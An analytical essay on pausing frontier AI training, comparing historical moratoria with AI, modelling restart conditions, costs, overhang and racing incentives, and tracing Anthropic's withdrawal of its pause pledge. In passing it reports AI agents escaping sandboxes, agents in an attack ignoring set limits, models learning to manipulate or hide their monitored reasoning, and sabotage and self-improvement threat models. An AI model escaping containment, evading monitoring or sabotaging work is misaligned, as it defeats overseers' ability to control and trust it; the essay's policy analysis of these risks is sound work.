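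The government planned to spend six months on expert advice and three on writing a policy, but the pause lasted 38 months. Its advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, first had to design a study of risks and benefits, then wait for a contractor to carry it out. The board's draft report (NSABB, 2016) came 19 months into the pause. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department took another 11 months to turn it into a working procedure. Missing the schedule did not end the pause, because it continued by default until the government adopted a policy. The pause in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also last until officials finished their work.

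The advisers had concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research*, published on December 19, 2017, replaced the pause with a health department review of the riskiest studies before the agency funded them. Scientists still disagreed about whether such work was worthwhile. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the formal review "a small step forward" but thought it should reject these experiments. Collins did not see the policy as a significant change. According to *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*, officials had still not decided what to do with a handful of the paused studies when the pause ended.

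The government began a second suspension in May 2025 and has since extended it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered officials to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until they completed a new policy, which was due in 120 days. They published it on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. That policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), continues the suspension until agencies have issued guidance and set up a review body. The guidance is due by mid-January 2027.

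Some of the suspended research will never restart with federal money, because the policy prohibits funding for experiments that meet its definition of dangerous. Experiments that might meet the definition go to the review body. The definition is still disputed, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the wording is too vague.

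### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year once negotiations opened on October 31, if the Soviet Union stopped too. He would extend the halt one year at a time if an agreed inspection system was working and disarmament talks were making progress. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped.

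Even the definition of a nuclear explosion was unclear for very small releases of energy. The three powers had not agreed on any exemptions, so each interpreted the boundary for itself. During the pause, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, secretly ran about three dozen experiments that produced a little nuclear fission. The fission in each released less energy than exploding a pound of TNT, and the US government did not count the experiments as tests. France had not joined the pause, and it exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

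Negotiators learned during the pause that nuclear tests would be harder to detect than experts had thought, which made agreement more difficult. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had concluded that a network of about 170 land stations and 10 ships could detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons. American underground tests that autumn suggested that it would be difficult for the network to distinguish explosions of up to about 20 kilotons from earthquakes. Physicists also calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. The inspection system that was supposed to justify each renewal was never set up.

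Eisenhower extended the US halt in nuclear testing through the end of 1959 and then let the commitment expire. He announced that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. The pause continued for another 20 months with no end date, treaty or agreed condition for ending it.

In July 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that they would resume nuclear tests that autumn, and overruled an objection from the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The government announced the decision at the end of August and set off the first explosion on September 1. Dozens more followed within about two months, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union but did not start a large series in the atmosphere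 until April 1962.

No treaty prohibited the Soviet tests. The Soviet Union had promised not to test as long as the Western powers didn't, so it broke its promise unless France counted as one of them. Soviet officials did cite the French tests. Because the pause had no shared procedure for resuming tests, Khrushchev could prepare in secret and choose a moment that suited him.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

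The biologists who paused their work in 1974 gave up experiments and perhaps some prestige. Berg and his colleagues noted at Asilomar that nobody had yet put the new techniques to practical use, and Genentech, which built a business on them, did not open until 1976. A frontier AI developer that paused would be delaying its main source of future income, so it would have a stronger reason than the biologists had to interpret a vague condition for ending the pause in its own favor.

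The United States has only about five frontier AI companies, far fewer than the number of laboratories that could do recombinant DNA work. But the group that needs to agree grows during a pause, because a company slightly behind the leaders can reach the paused capability while they wait. The pause in nuclear testing began with three governments, and a fourth was testing within 16 months.

Officials enforced the gain-of-function pause by withholding public grants from biologists, but private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI training. A government would need another way to make AI companies wait until the conditions for restarting are met.

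A developer that pauses training still has a saved copy of the model, whereas a scientist who holds off on making a virus has nothing that could escape. The conditions of an AI pause therefore have to cover storage and internal use from the first day. Developers are better placed than the Asilomar scientists were in one respect, because they can test their own containment by attacking it and get results in weeks.

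### What a restart condition needs

A usable restart condition specifies a test, who judges the result, the deadline for deciding, and what happens if no decision is made by then. Each of the earlier pauses left at least one of these unspecified.

| Pause | What someone had to show | Judge | Deadline | If no judgment came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists at an international meeting | Early 1975 | Not specified |
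| Gain-of-function, 2014 | That the government had adopted a new policy | Federal officials | A goal of under a year | The pause continued |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | To extend the pause, working inspections and progress on disarmament | Each government for itself | One year at first | Each government could resume |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A confirmed fix and more attack tests | OpenAI | None published | The pause continued |

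Adopting a policy is a poor test for ending a pause, because officials can fail to adopt it for reasons unrelated to safety. Kestrel's condition, that an outside team attack for three weeks and fail, was better, but the rule should also limit easy retries. If a faulty environment has a 20 percent chance of surviving each attack by luck, a developer who repeats the test five times without fixing anything important has a 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent, chance of passing at least once. Requiring a new team and a longer test after each failed test would make a lucky pass less likely.

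Neither the developer nor an agency that has already decided to fund the work should judge whether a pause can end. The 2026 virus policy requires its review body to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and an AI panel could do the same. But the body only has to finish each review within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and the policy sets no default outcome for late reviews, so a proposal can stay blocked because the reviewers are busy.

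The default when the judge misses a deadline can matter as much as the choice of test. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a low trigger paused 275, of which 95 were dangerous and 180 were harmless. If the judge missed the deadline for one in five of each group, 19 dangerous models and 36 harmless ones would have no ruling. Keeping these models paused would needlessly delay the 36 harmless ones, while letting them restart would resume training of the 19 dangerous ones. Someone who thinks restarting a dangerous model is more than about twice as bad as needlessly delaying a harmless one should prefer that models stay paused by default.

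That default lets officials block a company by doing nothing, so the rule could send a late case to a second judge with its own short deadline. It could also allow a partial restart, much as Asilomar let the safer experiments go first. If the judges were late, Kestrel's developer might resume RL on mathematics problems but not on hacking tasks, and test a saved copy every week. Skill at mathematics could still make the model better at hacking, and the evaluators would then have to stop the run again.

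## What delay gains and what it costs

A developer that stops training at a capability threshold starts paying at once, in idle chips and late products. In return it gets time, which is worth having only if somebody uses it to make the next stage of training safer. The argument that this is a good trade has four premises:

1. The next stage of training carries a risk of harm that would be hard to reverse.
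2. Work during the pause can lower that risk.
3. That work needs models close to the threshold.
4. The cost is limited, because the pause is narrow and temporary.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith criticizes people who accept that AI might realistically destroy humanity unless developers slow down, but who still oppose any slowdown. He writes that their plan for that situation is in effect to die. He also thinks that many real-world slowdowns could do more harm than good. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself.

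### A risk that is hard to reverse

A company can't recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, or an agent that has copied itself onto other people's computers, the way it can withdraw a faulty product. Faults could also spread from one model to the next. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors" (quoted in PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*). The models that developers rely on to find such a fault might then have it too.

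Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

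In the same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and there is no record of similar events to check it against. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he also considers today's models low risk and worries about future AI that repeatedly improves itself. His statement therefore supports preparing to stop at a later threshold more than stopping now. Pachocki said "for much longer" but did not name a point at which full speed becomes irresponsible.

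### Whether the work lowers the risk

The evidence that delay helps is strongest for containment and monitoring. OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026 cut the time it took to notice an escape from days to minutes. Engineers can do this kind of work in weeks, so even a short pause is useful.

Alignment is harder. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of advances OpenAI had long been working on. But he sees weaknesses in both main methods. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents respected a limit against manipulating people but ignored others. Developers can also steer a model toward the well-behaved parts of the text it learned from, but enough later training on very hard goals can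 teach it to bend its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal.

Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's values carry over to new situations, and Pachocki doubts they will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, researchers could make containment much better during a six-month pause and still leave the main problem unsolved.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful. He wrote in a September 12 essay that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. This is a forecast that depends on how developers use the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Fortune (2026) that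 companies still seemed to lack "serious preventative controls" and should use the extra time to build them.

### Why time near the threshold may be worth more

Researchers can't develop some safety methods until the models those methods apply to exist. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Advances in reasoning models made this possible, and OpenAI saw its first promising results with such models only in mid-2023. A laboratory that had stopped training new models in 2022 would have had no reasoning model to study.

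The problems also change as models advance. OpenAI's evaluations suggest that it can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, some of which developers have to supervise during training. They have become better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Researchers who had only o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, would have learned much less about these difficulties.

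In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom builds this idea into a model of when to launch superintelligence. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress while researchers have only weaker systems to study. Once the real system exists, they get a "safety windfall", because they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. He assumes that progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, moderate again for several years, and then slow for a long period.

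On these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years just after the system becomes available. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, it is also worth hurrying to reach that point. He also models safety tests and finds that adjusting the delay to the results works better than fixing it in advance, because developers can launch early when tests go well and wait when they go badly. This supports the basic idea of tying a pause to a capability threshold rather than a date.

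But Bostrom assumed the windfall rather than measuring it. His pause also comes after a system is built but before it is widely deployed, whereas a threshold pause interrupts training. In the invented case, Kestrel's developer can study the week-eight copy as closely as it likes, but what it learns will make later versions safer only if they resemble that copy.

AI can also make the researchers faster. Suppose models near the threshold made safety research 1.75 times as fast. Six months of work with them would then achieve as much as ten and a half months without them. Carlsmith points out that the speedup doesn't remove the need for delay, because automated researchers still need time to do the work.

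The closer developers get to the point where models become dangerous, the more likely they are to pass it without noticing. But they might not have to get very close to benefit from the models. A contributor to the discussion of *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* argues that models are improving faster at programming and mathematics than at covert sabotage. If so, models could double the speed of research before becoming seriously dangerous, and developers could pause then. The contributor concedes that good tests of alignment don't exist yet and that models might soon start reasoning in a form that people can't read.

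PauseAI favors an immediate pause. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that someone facing an uncertain deadline should assume the earliest possible date. Bostrom thinks pausing too early could do harm beyond the lost time, because if the pause seems pointless, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

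### Whether the cost stays limited

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and its customers kept their service throughout. A longer pause in training would not have to stop economic growth either. In a podcast interview summarised by Reed, a guest describes a large "product overhang", meaning that people and businesses are so far from making full use of existing models that they could spend years learning to use them better.

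This premise fails if the pause does not end, or if it overruns as badly as the 2014 gain-of-function pause did. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium on AI could become a permanent ban without anyone formally deciding on one. The premise also does not fit PauseAI's proposal, which has no set length and would last until there was broad agreement that developers could build frontier AI safely. Supporters of that proposal have to argue that the danger justifies a very large loss.

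### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose the next stage of Kestrel's training carries a 4 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the world $20 trillion, and a six-month pause would cut that chance to 2 percent. The finished model would bring $400 billion a year in benefits, so the delay would cost $200 billion.

The expected loss from disaster is $800 billion without the pause (4 percent of $20 trillion) and $400 billion with it. The pause saves $400 billion on average and costs $200 billion, so it is worthwhile.

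More generally, let *p* be the risk without a pause, *s* the share of that risk the pause removes, *L* the loss in a disaster and *C* the cost of the delay. The pause is worthwhile when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the break-even risk is *C* / (*s* × *L*). In this example, that is 200 / (0.5 × 20,000), or 2 percent, and the developer should keep training if *p* is lower.

| Share of the risk the pause removes | Break-even risk if a disaster costs $20 trillion | Break-even risk if it costs $200 trillion |
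|---|---|---|
| One half | 2% | 0.2% |
| One quarter | 4% | 0.4% |
| One tenth | 10% | 1% |

People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the pause. Someone who thinks the risk is 4 percent, and that six months of work would remove only a tenth of it, should oppose this pause if a disaster would cost $20 trillion. Someone who counts human extinction as a possible outcome would put the loss much higher, and should support the pause at a much lower risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. In his model, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks, so the people running a company might set the break-even point higher than the public would.

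The length of the pause also matters. Suppose the first six weeks remove a quarter of the original risk and the remaining 20 weeks remove another quarter, as they might if the easiest repairs come first. The first six weeks cost about $46 billion and are worth it if the original risk was above about 0.9 percent. The other 20 weeks cost about $154 billion and are worth it only if the original risk was above about 3.1 percent. If the original risk was 2 percent, the developer should pause for six weeks and then restart.

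### Overhang: progress that builds up during a pause

The calculation assumes that training restarts where it stopped. But chip makers keep selling better chips during a pause, and researchers keep finding better methods, so a developer could advance very quickly once it restarts. Bostrom worries that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between.

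Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, so it would grow about 1.6-fold during a six-month pause. This figure covers new sales, not all the chips already in use. A developer's own gain depends on the chips it receives and could be larger. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 1.8-fold in six months.

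Better methods add to the jump. If they become 3 times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's worked case, six months adds a factor of about 1.7. Together with the factor of 1.6 from new chips, this lets the developer restart with about 2.7 times as much effective computation as it had when it paused. That is roughly what it would have had without the pause, but the increase would cover six months of progress in one step. Methods might improve less than usual during a pause, since researchers need chips to run large experiments and a pause would stop some of those.

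A sudden jump can cancel part of what the pause gained. If the jump raised the risk after the pause from 2 to 3 percent in the earlier comparison, the pause would save only $200 billion, the same amount it cost. However, the more the developer caught up, the shorter the six-month delay in benefits would become, and the less the pause would cost.

The jump is harmless if the safeguards are strong enough for the model that exists after it, so a developer that spends the pause protecting only the saved copy is not prepared. The developer can also spread the jump out by limiting its first runs after the restart and testing the model after each step. Evaluators had tested Kestrel every two weeks, so six months of stored progress equals 13 of their usual steps, and the company would have 13 chances to stop before it catches up. The danger is greatest if the company starts its largest possible run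 on the first day.

Overhang is a weak objection to a six-week pause but a strong one to a ten-year pause. PauseAI uses an older measure, graphics-chip performance per dollar, which doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computation after ten years. PauseAI would therefore also pause relevant chip improvements and some work on algorithms, although it admits limits on algorithms would be harder to enforce.

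In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander warns that during a very long pause, chips and methods may improve until someone can train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's computers. He therefore thinks whoever negotiates a slowdown should plan to finish the safety work within a few decades at most.

The essay *We're not ready* supports a ban on larger training runs even if chips and algorithms keep improving, because the ban would show other countries how seriously one government took the threat. The author has very low confidence in this view and considers an unevenly enforced executive order that the next president would probably cancel a separate case. Such an order would probably end for political reasons, whether or not the safeguards were ready for the jump.

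### Safety that developers learn by building

If safety research depends on advanced models, a pause on building them might stop the research it is meant to help. Researchers would have to test their ideas on older systems, which may not have the faults that matter in newer ones. After a long pause, they might have methods that work well only on outdated models.

PauseAI would let officials approve certain training runs, so that researchers could still learn from bigger systems whose safety they can assure. OpenAI did something similar without a regulator in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run and learned from smaller ones.

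If a fault appears only above a certain size, smaller runs will miss it, however many there are, and OpenAI's results still sometimes surprise Pachocki. Approved runs would therefore have to grow in stages, with a safety review before each increase. Developers would also learn from these runs how to make models more capable, so if a regulator approved too many, development would continue only slightly slower than normal.

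The objection is strongest against a ban that covers everything and lasts for years. PauseAI accepts that researchers might be unable to show that larger runs were safe, or to make enough progress without them. It suggests that people could then try raising human intelligence with other technologies, which would presumably take a very long time. Researchers are much better placed if the pause applies to one model, because they can keep studying the saved copy.

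### Benefits that arrive late

Bostrom's paper contains the most developed argument that delay would lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 31 million in six months. He believes superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it they would have about 1,400, which is how long someone would live on average if the yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40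 to 60 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, so it is no argument against a temporary pause. Bostrom treats delay separately. In his basic timing model, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls continuously at a rate *r* as safety work advances. The delay that gives the longest average life is

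*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the initial risk is 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if the work removes half the remaining risk each year, then falls to 1.3 years if it removes nine-tenths. The best delay is shorter at both extremes because waiting achieves little when safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

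Under this model, a short pause is much easier to justify than one might expect from the number of daily deaths. With an initial risk of 10 percent, a six-month delay raises average life expectancy if it cuts the risk below about 8.9 percent, but a ten-year delay lowers life expectancy even if it eliminates the risk.

These results also depend on a death rate that is too high for the near future. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day are less than 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At the actual rate, a six-month delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10 to about 9.7 percent, and a ten-year delay would be if it cut the risk to about 3.6 percent.

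Bostrom counts only people alive now. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that the best timing overall also depends on other important factors. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, so people who give those lives weight should accept longer delays. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom favours speed in the early stages, but in many of his scenarios he also recommends a brief pause near the end.

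The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old or seriously ill have less time to wait and should generally prefer an earlier launch, while healthy young people can wait longer. Bostrom argues that a society giving extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore move faster.

A particular pause may or may not delay a cure. Doctors can keep using existing models, and Bostrom himself expects clinical trials to slow the arrival of new treatments from AI just short of superintelligence. Pausing the training of a model that has become good at hacking might not delay a drug already in trials, but it could delay drugs nobody has discovered yet.

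A pause at a high level of capability could leave most of the benefits available, because people could keep using the AI they already had. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Alexander describes, the United States and China pause together in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and spend about ten years using that AI on alignment and other problems, including disease. Alexander expects this slower path to bring cures for cancer by 2035, though his optimism depends on many political and technical steps going well.

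The strongest argument Pachocki sees for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems, including rogue agents and AI that helps engineer pathogens. A pause would postpone those defences. During a pause, people could still use today's best models to repair software, which Pachocki considers urgent. He also says that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

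### Doubt about the danger

Many critics reject the argument's first premise. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies digital governance, disputes the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. In 2026 it pointed out that AI had spread widely in the three years since the open letter calling for a pause, yet humans had not gone extinct and US unemployment was only 4.3 percent. It also worries that companies encourage governments to treat AI as a weapon when they describe it as a grave danger.

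Other critics doubt the companies' evidence and motives. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, replied that these figures show AI is helpful, but not that it has made "a great leap" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before, and some sceptics saw the warning as business strategy.

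The criticism of the code figures is sound, since a company can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is better evidence, but even that is far from runaway self-improvement.

Humanity's survival since 2023 proves little, because most people who worry about extinction are worried about systems that don't exist yet. The suspicion about motives is a stronger objection to company statements than to those of individual researchers like Hubinger, who said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most important problem.

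People can support a threshold pause without believing in runaway self-improvement. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its hacking ability, and the Internet Governance Project agrees that Claude's skill at finding software flaws creates real security risks. A critic who rejects a limit based on automated research can still accept one based on hacking. If the critic says ordinary security work is enough, they need to explain why OpenAI's was not enough in July.

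For someone who accepts that a small risk exists, what triggers a pause matters more than the general argument. Suppose a sceptic thinks that one model in 200 would cause a disaster if training continued. That 0.5 percent risk is well below the 2 percent at which the six-month pause in the earlier comparison breaks even, so the sceptic should oppose pausing an untested model.

Now suppose evaluators use the invented hacking test from earlier, with the same error rates. A trigger of 10 successes out of 40 flags 95 percent of the disastrous models and 20 percent of the others. A flagged model has about a 2.3 percent chance of causing a disaster, which barely justifies the pause. A trigger of 20 flags 70 percent of the disastrous models but only 2 percent of the others, and a flagged model's chance of causing a disaster rises to about 15 percent. This sceptic should support a pause with a high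 trigger. A sceptic who thinks that hacking scores have nothing to do with the chance of disaster has no reason to support a pause with either trigger.

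## Why firms object to stopping first

A developer can accept that the next stage of training is dangerous and still refuse to stop before its rivals do. Anthropic has explained this refusal at length. In 2023 it promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stronger protection than the one below. The company committed to pausing whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to protect them. The commitment covered gains from better algorithms as well as from bigger training runs.

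Anthropic's staff were to test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. They aimed to set the tests so that a warning came while the model still had only about a sixth of the effective compute it would need to reach the dangerous level. If the warning came before the protections for the next level were in place, training would stop until they were ready or a closer study showed that the test was too strict. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock away the weights and consider deleting them.

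Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make a dangerous Claude acceptable, and it reserved the right to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

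Anthropic kept the pause in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. If a model in pretraining became as capable as one that already needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. But according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, version 2.0 also gave the company more room to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

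In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This account comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Holden Karnofsky (2026), who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's essay on if-then commitments before joining Anthropic and leading the work on version 3.0.

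### Why the company withdrew it

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without the general promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one paused to build safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

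Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Models had fallen into a "zone of ambiguity", where the company's tests could neither rule out danger nor demonstrate it, so reaching a threshold had done little to persuade other companies or governments to act. US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. No company could put some of the protections in the old policy in place alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could currently secure model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

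Karnofsky also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models had not reached the next capability thresholds, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the old standards by then except by pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have done the company great damage. Such pressure is a good argument against letting a company decide whether its own models have crossed a threshold that could force it to pause. Anthropic could have addressed this by giving the decision to outsiders and keeping its commitment to pause.

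The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps expert-backed teams make new chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's and apply them to more uses | Make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal the model |
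| A widely trusted model commits sabotage | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong case that the model will not sabotage anything in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Models automate research | Start ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment, publish the findings and get outside review | Make a strong case that neither leading states nor the company's own staff could cause a catastrophe with the model, and that it is unlikely to cause one itself |

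Anthropic calls its more detailed security and alignment goals public targets, not hard commitments. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals at the same level have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched.

Anthropic crossed its threshold for automated research in November 2026. Its old policy would have required a pause if the required safeguards were not in place. The new policy did not trigger an automatic stop, and with OpenAI's Astra models on the market, Anthropic would have struggled to show that it had a clear lead. It is unclear whether the company chose to stop any training anyway.

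### What the promise was worth

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. He still thinks admitting this in advance was better than quietly breaking the promises when the time came. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Critics there also objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

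Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also wrote that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for such policies. That may be true of his own aims, but Anthropic had told the British government that the pause was perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression it gave.

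Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but later saw the change more favourably. If the company had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but used its exemption, it would have had a reason to play down how much danger its own models added. They think it was better to drop the promise openly, but that something was still lost, because a pause would have been a credible warning that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect.

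Anthropic's promise to pause was a weak guarantee, since the company withdrew it before reaching the thresholds where keeping it would have hurt the company most. The promise was more useful as a deadline. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the old policy, which gave departments with other priorities a shared public goal. He hopes that the risk of embarrassment over a missed target will be enough motivation in future.

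He also predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's stops in the summer of 2026 are only weak evidence against this prediction, because they were short and most followed escapes rather than a test result specified in advance in a written policy.

### The race as a game between two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, reach the same threshold at the same time. Each has to decide whether to stop for six months, without knowing what the other will do. The amounts below are invented and in billions of dollars.

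If both firms continue, each earns 10. If both stop, each earns 8, because their new products come later. If only one stops, it earns 2 and the other earns 16. Each firm that continues also increases the risk of disaster, which adds 4 to each firm's expected loss. A firm's payoff is its earnings minus this expected loss.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets −2, B gets 12 |
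| A continues | A gets 12, B gets −2 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B stops, A gets 12 by continuing and 8 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and loses 2 by stopping. A does better by continuing either way, and so does B, so both continue and get 2 each. If both had stopped, they would have gotten 8 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In this example, whether or not its rival stops, stopping costs a firm 8 in earnings (16 − 8 if the rival stops, 10 − 2 if it continues) and reduces its expected losses by 4. More generally, let *c* be the earnings a firm gives up by stopping and *d* the expected loss it suffers from its own training. Stopping unilaterally makes sense for the firm when *d* is greater than *c*.

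A large lead makes *c* smaller. Suppose A is a year ahead and would earn 12 by continuing or 9 by stopping for six months, whatever B does. A would give up only 3 by stopping and still be spared 4, so it should stop. B would still be below the threshold when A restarted, so it would not add to the danger during the pause. Anthropic still commits to delaying in this situation.

A danger to the firm itself makes *d* larger. Suppose A and B are level again, but A's agents keep escaping and could wreck A's own systems or expose it to lawsuits, which raises *d* from 4 to 9. A then does better by stopping, whatever B does. If B continues, A loses 2 by stopping and 3 by continuing. If B stops, A gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing.

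OpenAI's September pause resembles this case and lasted only 11 days. If lost earnings are proportional to the length of the pause, it cost about 0.5 instead of 8. Even a modest danger to the company would justify that loss if the repairs removed the danger. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is therefore strong when a firm with close rivals faces a pause of many months, but weak when a firm needs two weeks to repair its own sandbox.

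Now suppose that each firm can see whether the other has stopped. This does not solve the problem directly, because A would still rather continue once it knows that B has stopped. But each firm can now stop on the condition that the other does, and restart if the other cheats. Say A secretly keeps training, and B finds out after *m* months and restarts too. If payoffs build up evenly over the six months, A gets

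12 × *m*/6 + 2 × (6 − *m*)/6 = 2 + 5*m*/3.

When *m* is below 3.6, this is less than the 8 that A would get by keeping its word. For example, if B finds out after one month, A gets about 3.7.

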